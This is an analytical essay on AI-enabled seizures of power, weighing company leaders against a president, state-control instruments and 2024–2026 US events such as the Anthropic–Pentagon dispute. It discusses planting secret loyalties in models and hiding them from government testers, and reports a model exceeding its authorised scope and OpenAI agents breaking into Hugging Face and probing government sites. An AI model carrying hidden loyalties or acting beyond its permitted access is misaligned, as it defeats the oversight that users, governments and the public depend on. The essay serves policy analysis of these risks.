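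This extra work hasn't yet sped progress up to the rates in the right-hand columns of the table of leads, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. The risk of a coup also depends more on how many people still work at the company than on the share of work that AI leads. If humans still supervise everything, plenty of employees could notice a plot. But if the share of work that Claude leads kept growing as it did between February and August, that protection might not last many years.

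Companies also keep some models to themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that it hadn't released. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that the company was shelving the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back an unsafe model is sensible, but it leaves a few people with a model that nobody else can use. The Astra case is mildly reassuring about coups, though, because a leader could hardly trust a secret plan to a model that exceeds its instructions.

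The competition has been close. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Kastner's chief executive needs more than a year to get from his first conversation about the plan to real power, and he stays ahead throughout. No company has recently had a lead that secure. But the count includes only models that outsiders can measure, and it doesn't show how large each lead was. It also covers a period before research had sped up much. If one company automated its research first, the lead might stop changing hands.

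Companies still have no armed force, and they depend heavily on states. They need chips that mostly come from a single Taiwanese manufacturer, electricity from grids that governments regulate, and courts that enforce their contracts. A suspicious government could cut off any of these. A hidden loyalty is attractive to a company leader because an open challenge would fail, but hidden loyalties aren't technically possible for now either. The yearly chance that a company leader seizes power therefore looks very low in late 2026, but the conditions that would raise it are worsening, except that competition remains close.

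### Before state control or after it?

The danger could plausibly peak either before or after the state takes control. Before then, a leader has private access to the best systems and few people watching, but no army to deploy them in. Afterward, a company that supplies the armed forces might have its models inside thousands of weapons, but officials would be monitoring it.

The fictional chief executive prepares in the first period and gains power in the second, so which period counts as most dangerous depends on how one dates a seizure. It seems best to date it to when other people lose their last realistic chance of stopping it, because a safeguard would have had to work by then. In Kastner's story this happens in August 2027, before the oversight committee exists.

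A leader's fear of losing the company makes the earlier period more dangerous, and that fear has a precedent. Kastner mentions Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the building of the first atomic bomb and lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose proliferation. If officials discussed plans for state control for a year before carrying them out, company leaders would have a year to prepare.

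The later period has better defences against a company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, and names the National Security Agency among the bodies that can test for one. The executive branch has no such incentive to catch a model that favours the executive branch. Some of the checks that armies use against foreign spies in their supply chains would also catch a disloyal supplier. These defences would make it considerably harder to start a new plot, but they might fail against a secret loyalty that a leader had planted years earlier with much better AI than the testers had.

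The leaders of AI companies are probably most dangerous late in company-led development, after AI has taken over most of the research but before officials can see how the companies train their models. This period could be very short. Davidson expects hiding a loyalty in a model to remain risky until quite late, and American officials were already involved in decisions about access to the newest models in 2026. If officials gain this view of training before loyalties become easy to hide, company leaders may never have a good opportunity to seize power.

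But a government could control who uses AI and still leave the training to the company. Officials might approve releases, sign large contracts and put representatives on a committee without anyone independent examining how the models were made. The company's leader would then keep their earlier freedom and gain an automated army as a customer. The danger would peak after state control had formally begun, when the company's models were running the army's weapons, and the peak would probably be higher.

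## How could a government take control of frontier AI, and who would gain?

Most of the tools a government could use to control frontier AI would give it access, a veto or money, but leave training to the company. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, though a small non-voting stake gives officials less control than the power to block a release does. The legal limits discussed below are those in US law.

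| Instrument | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Access to models for agreed uses | Training, other customers and the right to refuse |
| Security clearances and officials placed in the company | Information, and a say in who works on what | Formal decisions about research |
| Export controls and release vetoes | The power to block sales or launches | The blocked model |
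| Equity stakes | Revenue, and votes if the shares carry them | Day-to-day management |
| Compulsory orders | Priority access, and perhaps products the company doesn't want to sell | Ownership |
| Full ownership or a single state project | Command of training and use | Nothing, though its staff can leave with what they know |

### Contracts, clearances and vetoes

A government that buys AI can negotiate how it may use the technology. In January 2026, for example, the US Defense Secretary directed that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. A company can refuse such a contract, and although officials might try to punish it for refusing, the law limits how they can do so. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the Pentagon exceeded its statutory authority when it designated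 Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Even a company that gives in may not hand over much. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, imagines a government that forces a company to drop its contractual restrictions. Within a quarter, other companies have better models. The government then demands and gets access to the company's newest model. Officials find that it refuses some military requests because of how the company trained it, and they can't change the model.

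Classified work needs cleared staff, so the officials who grant security clearances help decide who sees the most sensitive systems. jhallard adds that AI companies employ many people on visas, and that a government could speed up renewals for the companies it prefers. These measures would split the workforce and slow research. Classification could also weaken a check on the company's leader, because an employee who would have told a journalist about a company secret risks prison for revealing a classified one.

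A government can't use a veto to make a company build anything, only to block what it does. A veto also reaches only some developers. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* points out that governments can control access to uranium, but AI know-how has already spread across thousands of researchers and many countries. A company could also challenge a veto in court. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether companies exercise free-speech rights when they train models, and a ban on releasing a model would raise a similar question.

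A release veto can also create exclusive access, because the company's leaders, and perhaps a few officials, can go on using the blocked model.

### Shares

How much control a government gains from a stake in an AI company depends mostly on the votes that come with it. Kalash (2026) suggests in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that governments could take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power, contracts or chips. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each big AI company, which could give officials a say in nearly every major decision. The Reuters columnist Dolan writes in *Automatic for the people?* that it is unclear how a government shareholder would use its influence, and whether it would increase its stake to gain more control.

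A company can choose to give shares away, but a law forcing it to would probably lead to a claim for compensation. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to even small stakes, on the grounds that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support.

A state that is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator has conflicting interests, so Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights. Without a barrier like this, a government that profited from the company would have a reason not to break it up, even if the company's leader was becoming dangerously powerful. The profits would also make the government a little less dependent on its taxpayers.

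### Compulsory orders

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets an American president direct private industry for national defence. It contains several powers, according to Rozenshtein. One lets the government collect information, and the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on training and safety tests. Another lets the government require a company to fill its orders before those of other customers, and agencies use it regularly. Under the broadest powers, the president can make a company accept a contract and can decide how it allocates its goods, services and facilities. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far courts would let it reach.

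The government could more easily defend an order to supply an existing model on new terms than an order to build a different one. It could argue that a model without usage restrictions is the same product under a different contract. The company could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. The regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

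Forced retraining is more open to legal challenge, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. The company could also argue that the government was making it express values it rejects. When the FBI wanted Apple's help to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, one magistrate judge refused to order it, although the government was relying on a weaker statute.

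A president attempting a coup with access to an existing model would have a capable assistant that may still refuse illegal orders. The ability to retrain the model matters a great deal because retraining could remove those refusals.

Officials may not need to win in court to make a company obey an order under the Defense Production Act. Breaking an order can bring criminal penalties, so the company would probably comply under protest while it sued, and the threat alone might change its behaviour. Presidents have also used the Act for much more than mobilising for war, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. One section also lets the government and private firms make voluntary agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

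The Defense Production Act needs periodic renewal, which gives Congress some control over it. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the latest extension ran through September 2026. In late October, Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) still described the Act as a source of presidential authority, in that case over petroleum.

### Ownership, and staff who can leave

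Full ownership would give the state control over training itself. The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A president also can't simply seize a company on his own authority. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress.

Compensating the owners of the leading AI companies could cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriation and proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", but American courts would be very unlikely to accept that. A government could more plausibly lower the price by applying pressure first. jhallard describes how investigations and threats of nationalisation might scare investors away until a company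 needed rescuing, when officials could demand board seats in return for help.

A government that buys an AI company can still lose its researchers. Much of what they know isn't written down, so it can't be seized, and many of the most important researchers are rich enough to leave. When jhallard wrote, Meta had hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still hadn't rejoined the leading American companies. In jhallard's scenario, the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

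But the staff's leverage may not last. If AI automates most research, a company that once depended on 200 irreplaceable people might depend on 15 executives, and governments have decades of experience managing companies like that. jhallard calls waiting for this "nationalization by patience". Automated research also makes company leaders more dangerous, so AI companies might be easiest for the state to take over at about the time their leaders pose the greatest threat.

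### Soft nationalisation or a single project?

People who expect soft nationalisation think officials will get the control they want without ownership. The state cares most about certain uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons design, and about keeping the technology from China. It can govern those uses by combining contracts, security rules and vetoes. Owning the companies would create enormous legal and political difficulties and add little control. Some AI laboratories, such as those at Google and Meta, are also closely tied to the rest of a very large business. People who hold this view expect the government to add measures over several years as its worries grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

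Others expect a single national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is the best-known person to have predicted this, and a congressional commission has called for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might be better if a government project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though he added that this didn't seem very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Those who expect a national project think officials would find the money and change the law to take ownership if they came to believe that AI would determine which country dominated the world.

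The disagreement is mostly about how frightened officials will become, and how quickly. Soft nationalisation seems the better forecast if they have years to react, but it is much less convincing if AI suddenly becomes far more capable. Soft nationalisation could also lead to a national project, since a company with security-cleared staff, classified projects and government directors would be easier to absorb.

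### Who inside the state gains?

Most of these instruments belong to the executive branch, so the head of state is most likely to gain. The Defense Production Act gives the president powers that he can delegate to a cabinet member he has chosen, and departments under the president sign the contracts. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state centralises frontier AI in a new agency and keeps exclusive personal access to systems with superhuman skill in politics and law. The systems help his party win landslides. He uses them to watch the public and take selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

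Security agencies gain less visibly, because they control clearances and use AI in secret. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that checks on military, intelligence and police use of AI are already weak. Companies can do little to oversee this use, since government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Legislatures often lack both access and expertise.

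A legislature therefore gains the least by default, but it could gain a lot by acting early. It can refuse funding, write limits into law and require that its members see what the systems can do. Once officials have worked for years under secret contracts, legislators may not know which limits to ask for.

The appointed head of a single project would also be a new candidate to seize power. This person would have the same access to the models as a company leader, but would face no rival companies or shareholders. The president could dismiss the head if he learned of a plot in time, but he would probably be relying on the project's own AI for that information.

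### Would one project make a seizure more likely?

Centralising AI development removes company leaders as rivals, but somebody still has to run the project, and Forethought gives several reasons why the total risk could rise. Nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, and if the project checked them itself, the AI doing the checking might have the same loyalties. The army couldn't use one developer's AI to watch another's. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best systems. Every ministry and automated weapon might also depend on the same supplier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that the president could work much more closely with one project than with several, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

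Merging rival AI companies into one project can raise the total risk that someone seizes power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three company leaders and a president each have a 0.5% chance of seizing power in a given year, or about 2% in total. Merging the companies removes the risk from the three leaders. If it also raises the president's chance to 1.5% and gives the new project head a 1% chance, the total rises to about 2.5%. Centralising lowers the total risk only if it removes more risk from the company leaders than it adds from the president and the project head.

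There is a serious case for a government-led project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI pulled so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government. It tentatively concludes that a government should lead such a project, because corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would be in charge. Democratic institutions have a better record and more legitimacy. Forethought also expects the state to intervene in a private project anyway, and thinks a project set up in haste would be worse.

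But in the same note, Forethought argues that a private company is less likely to reach such a dominant position, because its government has far more force and can monitor or seize it. A government's own project doesn't face those constraints. So a company would be less likely to end up ruling the world, but would probably rule it worse than a government would. Forethought would prefer a project shared between several democracies, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It says the note isn't an all-things-considered view.

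Forethought's coup report, by contrast, advises against centralising unless other risks require it. The two positions are compatible, because governments can lead AI development without merging it into one national project. But other risks might require a merger. A single project would end the race between Western companies and might invest more in safety. It could also be more secure, since a thief facing several projects needs to break into only the weakest. However, China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models. In 2024, Forethought's best guess was that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though Forethought was very uncertain. Someone who thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a coup could accept all of Forethought's points about coups and still favour one project.

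If the aim is only to prevent people from seizing power, the case against a single project seems stronger. The Business Times reports an argument by the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett that public ownership would stop AI firms from turning economic power into political power. But it would give the technology to people who already have political power. Courts and legislators could oversee a well-designed project, and the project could let many companies sell access to its models. As Forethought points out, though, those arrangements would depend on policy, and a project that became powerful enough might ignore them.

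### When a company leader and a president work together

Company leaders and heads of state may work together, though a ranking of single actors assumes that they obstruct each other. As a pair, they might deserve a high place in the ranking even if each deserved a low one alone. A president acting alone might have to fight in court to get a model retrained, and a chief executive acting alone would have to hide the model's loyalty from government testers. If the two agreed, the company would retrain the model willingly, and the president could tell the testers to leave it alone.

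A president could acquire an obedient AI system through a series of bargains with AI companies, before either side had thought about a coup. Companies want contracts, chips and permission to release their models, and a president may want models that refuse less. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports the view of Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, that AI companies have begun to talk about government intervention in order to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances. Karp is hardly a neutral observer, but the incentives he describes are plausible. jhallard imagines AI companies competing to be the government's most convenient partner, with safety rules changing to suit whoever is in office.

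Mistrust is the main weakness of an alliance like this, since both partners would presumably realise that the winner of a coup could later replace the other with AI. The chief executive might want a hidden loyalty in the models as insurance, and the president might want his own people inside the company to look for one. Either precaution could end the alliance. Any remaining rival companies would also have good reason to expose a competitor that was getting special treatment.

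An alliance between the president and the company's leader is probably most dangerous under soft nationalisation, when the leader still controls training and the president controls much of what the company needs. Under full ownership, a president who wanted an obedient model could instead appoint someone willing to build it.

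## Has control of AI in the United States moved toward the state since 2024?

Control of AI in the United States has moved toward the federal government since 2024, though not steadily, and mostly as a power to block things. In June 2026, officials kept users from accessing two of the world's most capable models for more than two weeks. But no official is publicly known to decide what a company trains, and most of the companies' promises since then are voluntary. Much of the new influence also depends on how one president chooses to use it, so it isn't always clear whether the state has gained power or only he has.

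| Date | Event | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A commission that advises Congress calls for a Manhattan Project for AI | Nothing |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump revokes Joe Biden's order on AI | Information, back to the companies: they no longer have to report on training and safety tests |
| August 2025 | The government takes a stake in Intel | Equity in a chipmaker, with almost no say in running it |
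| February and March 2026 | The Pentagon presses Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, then bars its products | Anthropic keeps its terms of use and loses the customer |
| 2 June 2026 | An executive order invites developers to show models to officials before release | Information and early access, if a company agrees |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | An export control stops the use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A veto over release, for 18 days |
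| Mid-2026 | Politicians and companies discuss public shares in AI developers | Nothing yet |
| September 2026 | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies | Information, in an unknown amount |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Promises; the audit reports go to company boards |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Coordination of AI policy, within the executive branch |

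### From 2024 to the Intel stake

In late 2024 the government already had some insight into frontier AI. Biden's order made developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a federal institute test new models before release. The state lost its legal right to those reports in 2025, when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order he signed in June of that year, still opens by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers.

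In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The commission wanted the government to give long-term contracts to the leading AI and cloud companies, which would have made the state a very large customer, though people often cite the recommendation as a call for nationalisation.

Congress hasn't created such a programme. The closest thing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, according to the list of orders in the administration's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to science, using the Energy Department's laboratories and data. It takes nothing from private developers. It might give the government more staff who can run large AI systems. Without such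 staff, a government would struggle to use an AI company it had taken over.

The government did acquire part of a technology company in August 2025, when it converted $8.9 billion of awarded but unpaid grants to Intel into just under 10% of the company's shares. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and would vote with the board on most questions. That is very little control for a stake of this size, and Intel makes chips, not frontier models. The deal matters more as evidence that a president can quickly get a large company to negotiate without using any of the instruments in the previous section. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, but the executive kept his job.

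The mid-2026 proposals for public shares in AI companies, described in the previous section, would have gone further because they concerned the developers themselves. No frontier developer is publicly known to have handed over shares as a result.

### The veto of June 2026

The order of 2 June restored some of the lost information, though companies would provide it voluntarily and through different agencies. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to set up classified tests of how well models can hack. The same agencies would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that companies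 could then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release.

The order also states that it gives no authority to create licences or permits for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department took an action that closely resembled licensing.

On 12 June Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government placed them under export control. The control required the company to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic presumably could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so Americans lost access too. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use, and the government said a trusted partner, which CNN learned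 was Amazon, had found a way around them. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said similar ones worked on other public models.

The government restored access in steps. In late June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His words are hard to reconcile with the White House official's denial, a few weeks later, that the administration approves releases.

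For 18 days, the state had a veto over two models that a company had already put on sale. The veto also applied inside the company, where some of the people who lost access may have helped to build the models. For the last few days of that period, the only outside organisations with access to Mythos were ones that officials had approved. This was exclusive access on a small scale, although there is no sign that anyone abused it.

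The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", so it seems to have been going along with the request only for the time being. The request may be the more important precedent of the two, because officials didn't need a legal instrument to make it. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of June some people in the industry were wishing for Biden-style regulation. With written rules, they would at least have known what to expect.

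The export control is limited evidence that control of AI has moved toward the state. It had a narrow stated reason and ended in negotiation. Anthropic complied, so no court decided whether the control was lawful. The company kept its models throughout, and the control, as reported, did not prevent it from training their successors.

### The dispute over terms of use

Earlier in the year the Pentagon had sought a say in what AI models may be used for, which a veto can't provide. Pete Hegseth, secretary of what the government now calls the Department of War, wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its limits because it was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company and to label it a supply-chain risk. These threats are hard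 to reconcile, because the first implies that the government needs Claude and the second that Claude is too dangerous to keep using.

The department carried out the second threat. On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two separate laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Two courts then reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one law illegal, because that law requires the supplier to have a bad motive and Anthropic had none. The judge also found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

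On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. The majority held that the act does not require a bad motive and that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable. It resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The department said people might die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

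An army that can't retrain its AI model has good reason to worry about whoever can, because a company that secretly controls an army's AI has one of the routes to power described earlier. But training a model to refuse is also one of the few ways to stop it from carrying out an illegal order. A legal test that ignores the developer's motive treats refusals meant to prevent illegal acts the same as refusals meant to give the developer control.

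A court let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose product might refuse its requests, though the Pentagon didn't get Claude on its own terms. In its petition for a rehearing on 13 October, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the small news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic had just lost in court, so it had an interest in describing the ruling that way. Still, other developers can now see that a refusal can lead to exclusion. If they respond by training their models to refuse less, the armed forces will get more obedient AI without any official intervening in the training.

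Anthropic could probably bear the direct cost. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that the company's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, which makes the contract about 0.3% of annual revenue. The true loss is larger, because defence contractors also have to stop using Claude in their work for the department. But the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

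The case was still open in late November. On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they are a reason not to treat September's ruling as final.

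### Promises and a task force

The events of the autumn mostly concerned the government's access to information about AI companies. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of these companies, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so the government could learn a lot about how they operate. The FTC has not published what it asked for.

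The White House accord sounds like a larger transfer than it is. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) signed it on 29 September. The law firm analysis Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
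- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports

The reports therefore go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires that the information reach the government.

The accord could still gain some force. Arnold & Porter point out that regulators might sue a company for deceptive practices if it broke such a public promise, and that government contracts could copy the commitments. The accord says that it may make sense to turn them into law over time. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has done what it promised.

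The Super Intelligence Force is a task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. He has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them. Under its charter, the group must also review the government's current mechanisms for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen federal responses under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Those recommendations would involve no new powers, but the previous section described how broadly the government might use its existing ones.

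### What the companies kept

Developers still decide what to train and when to stop. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). No public order required either pause. OpenAI decided what should follow the September incidents, even though some of the sites its agents had probed belonged to the government.

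The administration says it wants this arrangement. When the White House presented the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harms (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

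The companies have also become much richer. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to nearly $70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). A firm with that much private revenue doesn't need the Pentagon as a customer and can afford years of litigation, though it also has more to lose if officials block a release.

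Industry figures also influence the government. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and the venture capitalist David Sacks advise the president on AI, and Sacks held Clayton's advisory role earlier in the term. Nvidia is one of the companies that signed the accord.

All this is good evidence that the state does not direct AI development, but weaker evidence about the veto. An administration can oppose regulation in general and still step in when a particular model worries it, and in June this one did both within ten days.

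### The state or the president?

When a government gains power over AI, it matters whether an institution or a person holds it. A useful test is whether other officials could use the power over the president's objection, and whether it would pass to his successor. A reporting duty that Congress writes into law would pass easily to the next president. If companies hold back a model because someone close to the president asked them to, that influence may disappear when the president leaves office, and until then nobody else can do much with it.

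By this test, much of the control that has moved since 2024 is personal. Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks, who was no longer his adviser, had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR calls the version he signed on 2 June "scaled-back", but *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the final text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Either someone made the cuts within about a day, or the delay changed very little. In both cases, Trump's indecision held up federal policy on frontier models for twelve days.

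The Force also reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Its leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the vice president and the Treasury Secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Congress set up the FTC as an independent commission, but its chairman now helps lead a presidential task force while the FTC investigates the companies that the task force deals with. There may be nothing improper in this, but a company that wanted the investigation dropped would know to approach Ferguson.

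A smaller episode shows how quickly officials follow the president's wishes. On the day of the accord, Trump signed another order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order puts no duties on companies, but the federal standards institute soon began changing its communications. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". Axios reported that he had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That remark suggests that state regulation of AI is weak, but also that the president has personal control.

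Congress, by contrast, has gained almost no control over AI, and none of the steps in the table needed a new law. Trump also issued an order in December 2025 that aims to remove individual states' AI laws. The courts have had more influence than Congress through their rulings on the Anthropic designation, including one in California against the administration.

But an executive coup would take much more than personal influence over companies. To overthrow the constitution with AI, a president would need systems that obey him, or access that nobody else has, and there is no public evidence that Trump has either. Every president directs his departments and takes advice from friends, and it isn't known how far Trump was involved in the export control, which the Commerce Secretary handled in public. He has gained favours to grant or withhold, such as permission to release a model, a contract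 or a quiet end to a dispute. Those would help a president make a bargain with a company's leader of the kind described in the previous section.

### A verdict for each kind of control

| Kind of control | The state as a whole | The president personally |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lost a legal right in 2025; has since regained some, mostly by asking | Some, through a task force that reports to him |
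| Access | Early access when a company agrees | No sign of any that others lack |
| Terms of use | Cannot impose them so far, but can punish a refusal unless the full court reverses the ruling | Considerable pressure, since he joined Hegseth in accusing Anthropic |
| Veto over release | Yes in practice since June 2026, though no court has tested it | Probably, through his departments and informal requests |
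| Equity | A tenth of Intel, and no known share of a frontier developer | Influence over which companies get a deal |
| Command of training | None known | None known |

The veto is the most important change and the hardest to measure. If a company holds back a model after a phone call from the government, outsiders may never learn of the decision, or may attribute it to the company's own caution. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

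A lot else is secret. The NSA's tests are classified. Many military contracts are too, so the public can't tell which terms other developers accepted after Anthropic refused. Companies don't have to disclose how many of their employees hold security clearances. The order on terminology required the president's science adviser to send him a draft legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November. That definition could change which products existing laws cover, but the order doesn't say whether the draft must be published.

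The public record probably understates how much control has moved toward the state. Outsiders know a great deal about the Anthropic dispute because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and then sued. If a developer had quietly agreed to everything the Pentagon wanted, much less would be public.

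## When does command of automated forces matter more than control of the models?

Whoever trains a model can decide what it will refuse to do, but that power matters less once copies of the model run armed machines that take someone else's orders. Command of the machines probably matters more than control of the model when the machines can take and hold a capital, obey orders without checking whether they are lawful, and keep working if their supplier objects. Military AI already obeys without checking. According to Forethought, engineers design it only to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for staying within the law. But there is no public evidence that any army has machines that could hold a capital by themselves.

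### Why coups need soldiers

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups by soldiers and other elites between 1950 and 2010. Many coups involve no bloodshed, and Tom Davidson told AXRP that he finds Naunihal Singh's explanation for this in *Seizing Power* fairly compelling. According to Singh, soldiers don't want to kill their own countrymen, so in a crisis each wants to be on the side that will win, and a plotter has to make them all believe that he has already won.

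Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them. They may also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them everyone present has agreed to a coup, and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander concludes that the others support the coup.

Until then, the same expectations protect the government. Soldiers who hate a regime still expect their colleagues to arrest them if they rebel, and they are usually right. American soldiers' loyalty to the constitution is also an obstacle. Davidson mentions that Donald Trump had friction with the armed forces when he wanted their help to deter protests.

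Plotters also need cooperation after a coup. In Ghana, one military government faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

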